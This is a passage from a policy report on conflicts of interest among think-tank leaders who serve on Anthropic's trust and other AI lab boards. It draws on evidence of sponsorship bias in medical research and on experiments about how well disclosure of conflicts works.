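According to press reports that December, RAND staff had helped the Biden administration with its executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Such a rule would affect Anthropic. RAND also runs research centres for federal agencies, and US procurement rules require such centres to be free of organisational conflicts of interest. Neither fact proves why Matheny left, but together they suggest that his position was unusually awkward, since he led one of the government's main advisers on AI while helping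 to oversee a lab.

Fontaine was chief executive of CNAS when he joined the trust in June 2025, and he still held both posts in October 2026. Anthropic valued his national security experience, which included work at the National Security Council and the State Department and four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Exports of advanced chips and the military use of AI, the two subjects on which CNAS most needs to be careful, are also national security subjects.

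Anthropic has argued for tight controls on chip sales to China, which would also hold back some of its competitors. If CNAS recommends such controls, Fontaine's second role is a weak explanation, because CNAS researchers were already writing about how to stop chip smuggling into China in 2023, two years before he joined the trust. A policy that hurts Anthropic would be a better test. In 2026 the Trump administration temporarily barred the company from selling its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners, as Business Standard reports. It would be more reasonable to suspect that Fontaine's role influenced CNAS if it had favoured strict chip controls but opposed that order without a convincing explanation. Nobody seems to have compared its positions on the two policies.

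The conflict is more delicate when CNAS writes about military AI. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology in 2026 after a dispute over what the armed forces could use it for, and Anthropic went to court. A CNAS report on whether suppliers may restrict the military's use of their models would bear directly on that case. Fontaine might sympathise with Anthropic because he helps choose its directors. But CNAS writes mainly for the Pentagon and its donors include defence contractors, so he might instead treat Anthropic too harshly in order to reassure the defence officials CNAS relies on.

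Fontaine's place on the trust is public, but someone who reads a CNAS paper on chips may never have seen Anthropic's announcement. That announcement described no arrangement to keep him out of CNAS's work on chips, military AI or Anthropic. CNAS may have made one privately, but it would be hard to follow fully because a chief executive hires the researchers, raises the money for their work and decides which programmes should grow.

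RAND's position as a government contractor probably helps explain why Matheny left the trust while Fontaine stayed, and Matheny may also have been more cautious. The severity of the conflict does not seem to explain the difference. Fontaine has served far longer than Matheny did, the subjects are at least as important, and CNAS is much smaller than RAND, so its chief executive is probably closer to each report. Anthropic accepted in Matheny's case that running a policy institute could conflict with serving on the trust, but it has not publicly explained why CNAS is different.

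There is still a decent argument for letting Fontaine stay. When Matheny left, the trust lost an expert on security and technology, and it did not announce another trustee with that background until Fontaine, eighteen months later. Paul Christiano had also left by then. In October 2026 none of the four trustees had made a career in AI safety research, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If everyone with a policy or research post had to leave, as Matheny did, the remaining trustees would have fewer conflicts but would know less about the risks the trust exists to control.

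### Bernanke at Brookings

Ben Bernanke, who joined the trust in July 2026, has a milder conflict. He is a distinguished fellow at Brookings, not its president, so he doesn't control its budget or its choice of research on AI. He also seems unlikely to play down the dangers of AI to please a lab, since in 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

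The risk lies in what Bernanke says about the economy. NDTV Profit linked his appointment to fears that AI will replace office workers and that AI spending has become a financial bubble. Investors would pay close attention if a former Federal Reserve chair dismissed talk of a bubble. His remarks could affect Anthropic's share price, because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. He would gain no money from this, but readers of his remarks would still want to know that he helps choose Anthropic's directors.

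### Cuéllar's path from the California study to Anthropic

Cuéllar's case involves every stage at which a tie to a lab might matter. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts how the state should regulate the most powerful AI models. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. Their final report, published in June 2025, informed SB 53, which became law that autumn with Anthropic's support. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion.

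Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Cuéllar had joined the trust. He was still running Carnegie and chaired the Hewlett Foundation, which makes grants to policy institutes. He already planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. On 4 August, Anthropic instead named him its first chief global affairs officer, and he left the trust to take the job. He reports to Daniela Amodei and manages the company's relations with the US government and other countries where it is expanding.

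Cuéllar had been a trustee for a little over six months, and for most of that time he was also president of Carnegie. During those months the trust appointed Narasimhan to the board and probably Chris Liddell too, since loops infers that Liddell filled one of the trust's seats. Those directors help supervise the executives, including the one Cuéllar now reports to. If he was discussing a job while helping to choose or assess directors, he had a strong reason to stay on good terms with her and her brother. The start date of the talks is not public, so outsiders can't tell how long any overlap lasted or whether he stayed out of any decisions.

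Nothing in the public record shows Cuéllar did anything improper. He was one of several people who led the California study, and it came before his appointment to the trust. Legislators decided the contents of SB 53, including the cap on fines, and the law also put new duties on Anthropic. His plan to return to Stanford suggests he did not join the trust to get a job at the company. Anthropic announced both appointments, and as a former judge who has served three presidential administrations, he is an obvious choice for a job dealing with governments.

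Cuéllar had links to people around Anthropic before he joined its trust. Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, was a visiting scholar at Carnegie until January 2025, while Cuéllar ran it. That may have helped Anthropic notice him. A shared workplace is weak evidence that the company influenced the study, though a critic could cite it, and nobody has pointed to a passage that changed to suit the company.

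### What a cooling-off period would have changed

A cooling-off period could start when someone finishes government work, leaves a think tank or leaves the trust. The choice matters a lot for Cuéllar. The dates below assume his state work ended with the final report in June 2025.

| Rule | Effect on Cuéllar |
|---|---|
| One year between advising a state on AI and any role at a lab | He could not have joined the trust until June 2026, but could have taken the job in August |
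| Two years between advising a state on AI and any role at a lab | He could not have taken either role until June 2027 |
| One year between running a think tank and working for a lab | He could not have taken the job until July 2027 |
| One year between the trust and working for Anthropic | He could not have taken the job until August 2027 |

The first rule would have delayed his appointment to the trust but not his job at the company. That is backwards, because an employee has much closer ties to the company than a trustee does. A two-year wait would have covered both roles, but it would also apply to almost anyone who had recently advised a government on AI, and many good people might then refuse to advise governments at all.

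The fourth rule addresses the problem more directly. A trustee who can't join the company for a year has less reason to court its executives, and outsiders don't need to find out when any job talks began. US law has a similar rule for auditors. Since 2002 it has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. The concern is that auditors who hope for a job with a client might go easy on its accounts, much as a trustee who hopes for a job with a lab might go easy on its directors.

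Cuéllar would have lost little by waiting, since he had a post at Stanford to go to, but Anthropic would have lost more because it hired him during its disputes with the Pentagon and the White House. Other trustees could lose more than Cuéllar. A year's wait is a lot to ask in return for a one-year term, and Anthropic would probably find it harder to recruit trustees who might want to work at a lab later, including some who know the most about AI safety.

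A lighter rule would require trustees to tell their colleagues as soon as they start discussing a job with the company, and to leave the trust if the talks become serious. This would have let Cuéllar take the job in August. But it relies on trustees admitting that a friendly conversation has become a negotiation, and on the trust announcing their departure promptly. The one-year wait is cruder but much easier to check. Anthropic could adopt it without a new law by promising not to hire anyone who has been a trustee in the past year.

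### Stubbs and Harvard's access to Claude

Christopher Stubbs went from advising one of Anthropic's customers to overseeing Anthropic. Until October 2026 he was senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped obtain access to several companies' models, including Claude. He joined the trust less than three weeks after the dean announced that Stubbs was leaving the post, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

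Leaving first was sensible, since he could hardly have advised Harvard on whether to buy from Anthropic while serving as a trustee. But three weeks is a short time to find, vet and elect a trustee, so the trust may well have approached him while he was still advising the university. He also remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, which gives him a conflict whenever it compares Claude with a rival's model. He can easily resolve this by leaving the room for those discussions. Harvard would have more trouble filling his old job with someone who has no such tie, since his successor, Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

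## Evidence that outside ties change research

If Christopher Stubbs now rates Claude above its rivals, nobody on his Harvard committee can tell whether his seat on Anthropic's trust influenced him, because he might have preferred Claude anyway. Detecting such an effect requires comparing many people or studies, some with ties and some without. Medical researchers have done this for decades, mostly with drug trials, which are easier to compare because they test similar things in similar ways. People who study AI research have counted many ties but so far measured few of their effects.

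### Company money in drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled findings from 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

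| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies. So if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be very useful.

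They also looked for ordinary flaws, such as poor methods of assigning patients to treatments or losing track of patients. Company-sponsored studies were no worse on these points, and they were better at blinding, or keeping people in the trial from knowing who receives which treatment. A reviewer who checked only for the standard flaws could therefore approve a whole set of trials that favoured their sponsors.

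Companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics under different funders. Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, a gain of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. It was also 73% more likely to appear the most effective drug in the trial.

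Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker paid for the trial, or if an author worked for the maker or declared a tie to it. Some of the effect may therefore come from personal ties, which resemble a dual role more than a research grant does. Rosa Ahn, Salomeh Keyhani and colleagues examined such ties separately in a BMJ paper described in Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials*. More than half of the lead investigators in their sample of drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Those ties were associated with positive results even after the team accounted for who funded the research.

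*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that, among the 409 industry-sponsored trials in its sample, results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of those with an industry-affiliated author and 78.8% of those without one (odds ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.6). But companies may involve their own staff most in the trials they expect to succeed, so affiliation may not have caused the difference.

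### Academic leaders on company boards

Academic leaders commonly sit on the boards of health-care companies, but the available figures are only counts of these ties. They do not show whether a medical school tests a drug differently when its dean is a director of the company that makes it. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports a study in which 19 of 47 drug companies had at least one director who also held a leadership post at a US academic medical centre. Another study found that directors of 180 US health-care companies were affiliated with 85 non-profit academic institutions, including 19 of the 20 medical schools with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health.

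Effects are also hard to locate. *A Framework for Assessing the Permissibility of Academic Leaders' Outside Activities* (McCoy, Gaines and colleagues, 2025) points out that leaders' outside activities create conflicts for their institutions as well as for themselves. A dean with ties to a company may write nothing about it while junior staff quietly avoid it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) gives the example of Robert Prichard, a former president of the University of Toronto who was a director of Imasco, a large tobacco company. It cites such appointments as one way the industry could delay universities' decisions on tobacco. That is plausible, but a single case can't establish it.

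### Where the bias gets in

The Cochrane reviewers thought a sponsor could influence a study in several ways, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). Researchers can partly separate four of these: the choice of question, the design, selective publication and the wording of conclusions.

Oostrom found that drug companies tend to compare their own drugs with weaker ones, a choice that largely determines the result before the trial starts. A researcher who is also a director of an AI lab can make a similar choice by writing about chip exports instead of her lab's safety testing.

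Oostrom found no sign that sponsors of drug trials gained by choosing favourable doses, trial lengths or patients, although the data don't cover every feature of a trial. Economic models leave more room for judgment than trials do because they depend on assumptions about costs and benefits. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study judged the company's statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to be good value, even against competing statins. Policy research is closer to these models than to a blinded trial. When RAND reviewed *AI Security Priorities* (2026), whose authors had declared financial or institutional interests, it asked the reviewers whether the interviews, the workshop or the scoring could have favoured parties with a conflict.

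Selective publication accounts for most of the effect that Oostrom measured. The sponsor's advantage shrank when the data included unpublished trials, and it was smaller after leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Published studies can also omit findings. According to the James Lind Library, Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial protocols from the 1990s with the later reports and found that whether an outcome appeared depended partly on its statistical significance. The trial investigators denied suppressing anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that company scientists who see results first can change or abandon a project without anyone knowing.

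A think tank researcher who sits on a lab's board can drop an idea before she mentions it to anyone, and her duty of confidentiality sometimes requires her to. The lab can't withhold a think tank's report as a drug company can withhold the results of its own trial, but think tanks have no register of abandoned drafts that would show what was dropped.

A study's conclusions can be more favourable than its evidence supports, even when the numbers are sound. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments and found larger benefits in the independently funded studies. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. The risk ratio was 1.26, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.60, so chance could just about explain the gap. A seat on an AI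 lab's board could easily affect a policy paper in the same way, because a researcher can change "serious failure" to "open question" without feeling that they are lying.

A role overseeing or advising an AI lab is more likely to change which papers a researcher writes, what she leaves out of them and what she concludes than to change a number that other people can recalculate.

### Ties and topics in AI research

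Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received awards or grants from large technology companies. They could determine this for 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When they also counted graduate funding and past jobs, the number rose to 32 of 33.

If none of the 118 professors whose funding was unknown had received company money, the overall share would fall from 52% to 29%. Ethicists had received company money at the same rate as professors who worked on any kind of AI (58%), so the figures don't show that companies singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that such funding changes what professors work on, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

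Later studies have larger samples. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Of those papers, 27.65% had a company-affiliated author, as did more than a third of those from 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. The gap may exist because company money buys better computers, attracts better researchers or both. Neither study tested whether the papers' findings favored the companies.

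There is some evidence that AI companies and universities study different topics. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with papers from six US universities. Company work on safety and reliability concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Both groups neglected risky areas of use such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, which were the subject of only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which will have missed some. The study also compared employers, and what a company's own staff publish is a poor guide to what a think tank researcher on its board would write.

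The most careful study of topic choice, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. It checked whether their authors had recently received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and found at least one such tie on 49% of the papers (95% credible range 43% to 55%). Ties were unusually common among papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare among papers on the dynamics of the platforms, which is roughly what one would expect if companies preferred research on their users to research on their products.

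Industry ties were also common among the editors who decided what to publish. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with a recent tie. A think tank leader who oversees or advises a lab has similar influence over colleagues' work, with less outside scrutiny.

### Did the tie change the researcher?

If lab directors wrote more favorably about their labs than other researchers did, that alone would be weak evidence that their seats had influenced them. A seat might change someone's views, but a lab may also invite people who already agree with it, and people tend to accept seats at labs they think well of. OpenAI cited Helen Toner's research when it appointed her, and Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both praised Anthropic as they joined its trust.

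Bak-Coleman and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether industry ties shift scientists' priorities or whether companies support scientists whose priorities already suit them. Oostrom could largely separate the two explanations because different funders had paid for trials testing the same drugs against each other. This method would be hard to apply to think tanks, because they almost never produce the same report twice under different donors.

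It is also hard to tell whether donors change what advocacy groups and think tanks publish. In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), Justin Farrell analysed texts from 164 organisations that cast doubt on climate change or opposed action on it. Those with corporate funding were more likely to publish polarising material. The money may have made them more combative, or companies may have chosen to fund groups that were already more combative.

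The way a lab chooses its directors can still distort public debate, but it calls for a different response. Asking a director to stay away from papers about her lab may limit the board seat's influence on her, but it doesn't address how the lab chose her.

### How far the drug evidence applies to labs

A drug company pays for a trial, and a good result helps it sell the drug being tested. OpenAI did not commission Toner's paper and paid her nothing for her seat. Most of the bias Oostrom found came from unpublished trials, and a lab has no comparable control over what CSET or RAND publishes. It is also often unclear which policy would benefit a lab, whereas a drug company always wants its drug to work.

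A safety researcher on a lab's board is supposed to restrain the company, which may matter even more. Someone who joins a board expecting to say no could become more critical as she learns more, or could overcorrect to prove her independence. Toner criticized OpenAI in a paper while she was still a director. The evidence from drug research doesn't establish whether a board seat would make the average safety researcher more or less critical of the company.

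In other respects, the comparison understates the risk. Unlike a drug trial investigator, who owes the sponsor no duty of loyalty, a director owes one to the lab and must keep its secrets. A grant covers one study, while a board seat can last for years and affect everything a researcher writes about AI. Drug trial results tend to favour the sponsor despite protocols, blinding, registers and regulators, and policy papers have few of these safeguards. Ahn's team also found that personal ties mattered even after allowing for who paid for the trial, so the lack of a research grant from the lab is only partly reassuring.

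The medical evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that honest experts are unaffected by outside ties, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be at AI labs. Neither the 27% from Cochrane nor the 49% from Oostrom can be applied to a think tank researcher with an unpaid seat at a lab.

### A study that could measure the effect of a lab seat

None of these studies measures how a seat at a lab changes a researcher's output. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that their public data can't detect board membership at all. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they become affiliated with a company, but leave this for future research. The same design would suit directors, trustees and advisers:

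1. Collect everything each appointee published on AI in the three years before the appointment, during the role and in the three years after it.
2. Match each appointee with several researchers of similar seniority who write on similar subjects and have no lab role. Some should work at other institutes, because an appointee's own colleagues may also start to go easy on her lab.
3. Remove the names of authors and labs, then have two people independently rate how critical each paper is of the lab. Count the papers that ignore the lab as well.
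4. Publish the plan before collecting the ratings, so that nobody can choose the most striking measure afterwards.
5. Subtract the change among the matched researchers from the change in the appointee's work.

The subtraction matters because researchers across the field may change their minds about a lab at the same time, as they did about OpenAI after ChatGPT. In this invented example, each figure is the share of papers that criticise the lab.

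| | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointee | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
| Matched researchers | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Estimated effect of the seat | | | −25 points |

This design addresses much of the selection problem by comparing each appointee with her earlier self, which cancels out any constant liking for the lab. If she was already warming to the lab when it approached her, that trend would not cancel out, so the study would have to check whether her views and those of the matched researchers had been moving in parallel before the appointment. A better comparison group would be people whom the lab seriously considered but did not appoint, or who turned the seat down, though only the labs could supply those names.

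Studying the years after an appointee leaves would help explain any effect. If her criticism returned then, she had probably been holding it back because of the seat. If it didn't, she may have changed her mind, or she may still have been bound by confidentiality.

The biggest weakness is the small sample, since this report's list of dual roles since 2017 includes only ten people. If the estimated effects varied between them with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval around the average would extend about 14 points either way. The study could detect a very large drop in criticism but would probably miss a moderate one. Adding university researchers who advise labs would enlarge the sample, but it would also mix rather different roles.

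Several of the ten also ran institutes, so most of their influence would be on other people's papers. For them, the study should compare each institute's whole output with that of similar institutes. Even then, it would miss private advice to officials, which leaves no publication to rate.

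## Disclosure and what readers do with it

Think tanks mostly rely on disclosure because they have no measure of how much overseeing or advising a lab changes a researcher's work. The researcher reveals the tie, and other people decide how much it matters. Experiments suggest that people often judge this badly, even when the disclosure is honest and clear.

### Employer, board, funder, reader

An employer can do more with a disclosure than any other reader, provided the disclosure arrives before the work starts. The employer can give the paper to a colleague, find a sceptical outside reviewer or refuse to let the researcher take a role at the lab. It can also look at details the researcher would not want to publish, such as a spouse's salary.

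When a think tank researcher oversees or advises an AI lab, the lab's board needs to know about her think tank job, the think tank's donors and anything she is about to publish on the lab or its rivals. The directors can then agree with her on what she may write, and stop sending her documents she doesn't need. Such an agreement might have prevented the dispute over Helen Toner's 2023 paper.

A funder can attach conditions to a grant or pay a second team to check the results. But the funder may have its own ties to the lab, as Open Philanthropy disclosed about its staff in 2017, which would make it badly placed to judge other people's ties.

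Readers can do the least about a conflict of interest. A congressional aide can't reassign a paper or ask to see the researcher's contract with the lab. She can trust the paper less or look for another source, but she may have only an afternoon to do it. In 2021, the watchdog group POGO told the National Academies that readers of the Academies' reports should not have to search for disclosures. It also wanted disclosures to cover past ties, since someone who has taken an industry's money before may hope to do so again.

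### What a useful statement contains

The OECD's *Helen Toner*, an undated biography on that intergovernmental body's AI website, describes her lab role in one sentence: "She is a member of the board of directors for OpenAI." Toner left the board in November 2023, but the sentence has no date. Nor can a reader learn from it whether OpenAI paid her or what she had to keep secret. A fuller statement would cover these points:

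| Item | What to state | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Title, voting power and access to secret information | Tell a director, who owes the lab loyalty, from an occasional adviser |
| Dates | Start, end and any talks about a future job | Spot ties that ended just before publication |
| Pay | The amount or a band, with travel | Tell a token salary from a second income |
| Equity | Holdings in the lab, its competitors and its suppliers | See whether the author gains if the lab does well |
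| Confidentiality | Duties of secrecy and any non-disparagement agreement | Expect gaps, and look elsewhere for what is missing |
| Relatives | Jobs and holdings of a partner or others in the household | Notice interests that the author does not hold herself |
| Institute's income | Money from the lab, as a share of the budget | Judge the pressure on her colleagues too |
| Review | Who read the draft, who chose them and what the lab could change | Decide how much the checking is worth |

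The OECD's sentence might then read something like the following, in which the researcher, her institute and their dealings with OpenAI are all invented.

> Maria Lindqvist has served on OpenAI's board of directors since 1 March 2022. The seat is unpaid, though OpenAI spent $3,100 on her travel last year. She owns no shares in OpenAI, its competitors or its suppliers. Her husband works for Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, and holds Microsoft shares worth $100,000–$250,000. As a director she must keep OpenAI's non-public information secret, so this paper may omit relevant facts. She has signed no non-disparagement agreement. Her employer, the Harbour Institute, received $250,000 from OpenAI last year, or 4% of its income. She wrote the chapter on chip exports and commented on the chapter on safety tests. OpenAI read a draft to check facts and asked for two changes, and the authors made one.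 The institute chose two other reviewers, neither of whom has ties to a lab.

A reader of this version would probably turn straight to the chapter on safety tests, and would know to look elsewhere for anything OpenAI has not published. Lindqvist should include the sentence about secrecy in everything she writes on AI, because if she added it only when she knew something damaging, readers could infer from it that she did.

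### The written rules

Of the five think tanks compared here, Brookings has the most detailed public rules. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires employees and resident scholars to get written approval before joining any outside board or advisory board, paid or unpaid. If the post is relevant to their work, they must list it on their Brookings web page within 30 days and normally leave it there until a year after it ends. They must also mention it in any publication to which it is directly relevant. Ben Bernanke joined Anthropic's trust in July 2026, so if he counts as a resident scholar under these rules and the trust is relevant to his work, his page should have listed it by the end of August. Staff must tell Brookings what they expect to earn when they ask for approval, but the policy doesn't require them to disclose it publicly.

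Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Policy for Outside Contributors* (2025) requires better disclosure. Authors who have no post at Brookings must report unpaid positions, financial interests above $10,000 (including those of close relatives) and anyone outside Brookings who had a right to review the draft. They must also say if a non-disclosure obligation covers any of those financial interests. However, the completed form goes to Brookings, which decides how much of it to print.

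CSET's *Funding Policy* requires staff to tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships and material interests that may overlap with their work. This covers an unpaid role at an AI lab, which the financial conflict policy of Georgetown University, CSET's parent, might not. CSET records what staff report in an internal register, which it reviews biannually and whenever a new project starts. Managers may then add a disclosure to a report or take someone off it. But readers cannot see the register, so if a report contains no disclosure, they can't tell whether there was nothing to disclose or a manager thought disclosure unnecessary.

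RAND's *Research Integrity*, a brief public account of its general policy, mentions staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure, but does not list what staff must disclose. The rules for its health researchers are far more exact. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) requires them to report all outside pay from the past year, shares worth more than $5,000 in related companies, and the same interests of everyone in their household. If a researcher fails to report an interest on time, RAND must check within 120 days whether the research was biased. The rule on board seats applies only to health-care organisations, so it would not cover a seat at an AI lab, but RAND could easily ask its AI researchers the same questions.

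The public funding guidelines of CNAS and the Carnegie Endowment are mostly about donors. CNAS keeps full control over donor-funded work and generally refuses anonymous gifts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* bars donors from approving drafts or choosing who takes part in a project. Neither set of guidelines covers a seat at a company, though both institutes may have internal rules that do. The omission is awkward because Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both joined Anthropic's trust while heading CNAS and the Carnegie Endowment, respectively. CNAS has a public rule that staff who advise political campaigns must do so in their own time and without CNAS resources, so it could presumably write one for advising labs.

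Academic publishing has a different gap, in that its disclosure rules can miss unpaid roles. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI research conference, has a *Funding Transparency Statement* that requires accepted papers to list their funding and any financial ties from the previous 36 months, however small, that might seem to have influenced the work. Because the statement covers only funding and financial ties, a researcher who sits unpaid on an AI lab's board could honestly leave that out. She would probably have to list the position in her profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, since NeurIPS (2026) asks for three years of affiliations there. But the organisers use those profiles to avoid assigning reviewers papers by people they have ties to, and someone reading the published paper is unlikely to check her profile.

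| Body | Outside positions | Donors or funding | Author statements | Main omission for a lab seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Approval in advance, then a public listing | Disclosure of outside support by outside authors | Ties directly relevant to the work | Pay, in the public listing |
| RAND | Mandatory disclosure to RAND | Names of funders that gave at least $100,000 | Sources of funding | A public list of what AI researchers must report |
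| CNAS | Political campaigns only | Yearly list of names | No public rule in the guidelines | Seats at companies |
| Carnegie Endowment | No public rule in the funding policy | Yearly list in bands | Project donors "may" appear | Seats at companies |
| CSET | Disclosure to managers | List in bands | Added where managers think it appropriate | Public access to the register |
| NeurIPS | Affiliations, for assigning reviewers | Support for the paper | Funding and other financial ties | Unpaid roles and relatives' interests |

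The donor lists are useful, but readers need outside knowledge to interpret them. RAND's *How We're Funded* shows that companies supplied less than 1% of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year. It lists Jaan Tallinn as a donor, but not the size of his gift or that he invested in Anthropic. CSET lists between $200,000 and $499,999 from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. In the year to September 2023, CNAS received at least $250,000 from Google's charitable arm and at least $100,000 from Amazon's cloud business. Google and Amazon are large investors in Anthropic. CNAS also received at least $250,000 from CSET that year, so a reader who searched only for Open Philanthropy's name could miss any of its money that came through CSET.

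### The coin-jar experiment

Even if every institute fully disclosed its conflicts of interest, readers would still have to adjust for them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well people do this, using 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw only briefly, from a distance. The others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the estimator read before guessing.

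Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value. In the control condition, advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two conditions, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, which gave the advisers a conflict of interest. The researchers told the estimators about this conflict in only one of those two conditions.

| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Average advice | Average guess |
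|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 higher. It also made the estimators more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase. Without disclosure, the conflict raised the advice by $3.68 over the control condition and the guesses by $2.60, or 71% as much. With disclosure, it raised the advice by $7.68 and the guesses by $3.93, or 51% as much. The estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more.

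Cain and his colleagues suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others may have felt it was fair to mislead the estimators once they had warned them. The estimators' problem was that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, even if they know it is unreliable.

### When disclosure helps

The same three researchers found support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They also found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

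Other experiments have had mixed results. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias if the listener could pay to punish the adviser. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that the harm faded when the players had experience and the advisers had reputations to protect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosure made little difference.

These results matter for think tanks because the advisers in the original experiment were students playing for a few dollars. A policy researcher publishes under her own name and wants people to believe her next paper, so disclosing a tie is probably less likely to make her exaggerate. There is less reason to think her readers will be better than the students in the experiment at discounting advice from someone with a conflict of interest.

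Even experts seem to have trouble judging how much a disclosed conflict should matter. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded its trial, even when the trial was rigorous. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly showed some reviewers at the medical journal Annals of Emergency Medicine the authors' disclosures. Across 1,480 manuscripts, this had no detectable effect on how the reviewers rated the papers, so they seem to have ignored the disclosures.

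Sunita Sah, a psychologist at Cornell University, has studied when disclosure does help. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), she and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose their conflicts of interest often avoided them when they could. This may be the best argument for making researchers publish what a lab pays them. A researcher who would be embarrassed to see a $100,000 fee printed under her name might turn it down, and then readers wouldn't have to discount her work because of it. Disclosure would deter fewer people from taking unpaid board or advisory seats, which they are usually proud to announce.

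Sah also found in 2019 that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional norm to put their clients first. That norm is strong among doctors but weaker among policy researchers, partly because it is less clear who the researchers' clients are.

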